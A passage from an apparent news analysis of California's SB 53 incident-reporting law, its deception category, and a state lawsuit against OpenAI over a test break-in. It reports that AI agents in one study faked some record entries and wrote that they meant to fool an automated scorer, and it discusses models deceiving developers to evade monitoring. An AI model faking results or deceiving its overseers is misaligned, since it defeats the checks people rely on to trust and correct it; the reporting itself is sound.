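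SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

That summary leaves out the law's category for deception. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests may be narrower than KQED suggested. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the records examined. But these were small-scale trials, and the agents wrote that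 they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it would be difficult to show that the faked entries made one materially more likely.

Bonta's lawsuit instead relies on California's laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. Those claims concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public, so the court may never need to decide whether the break-in was an accident.
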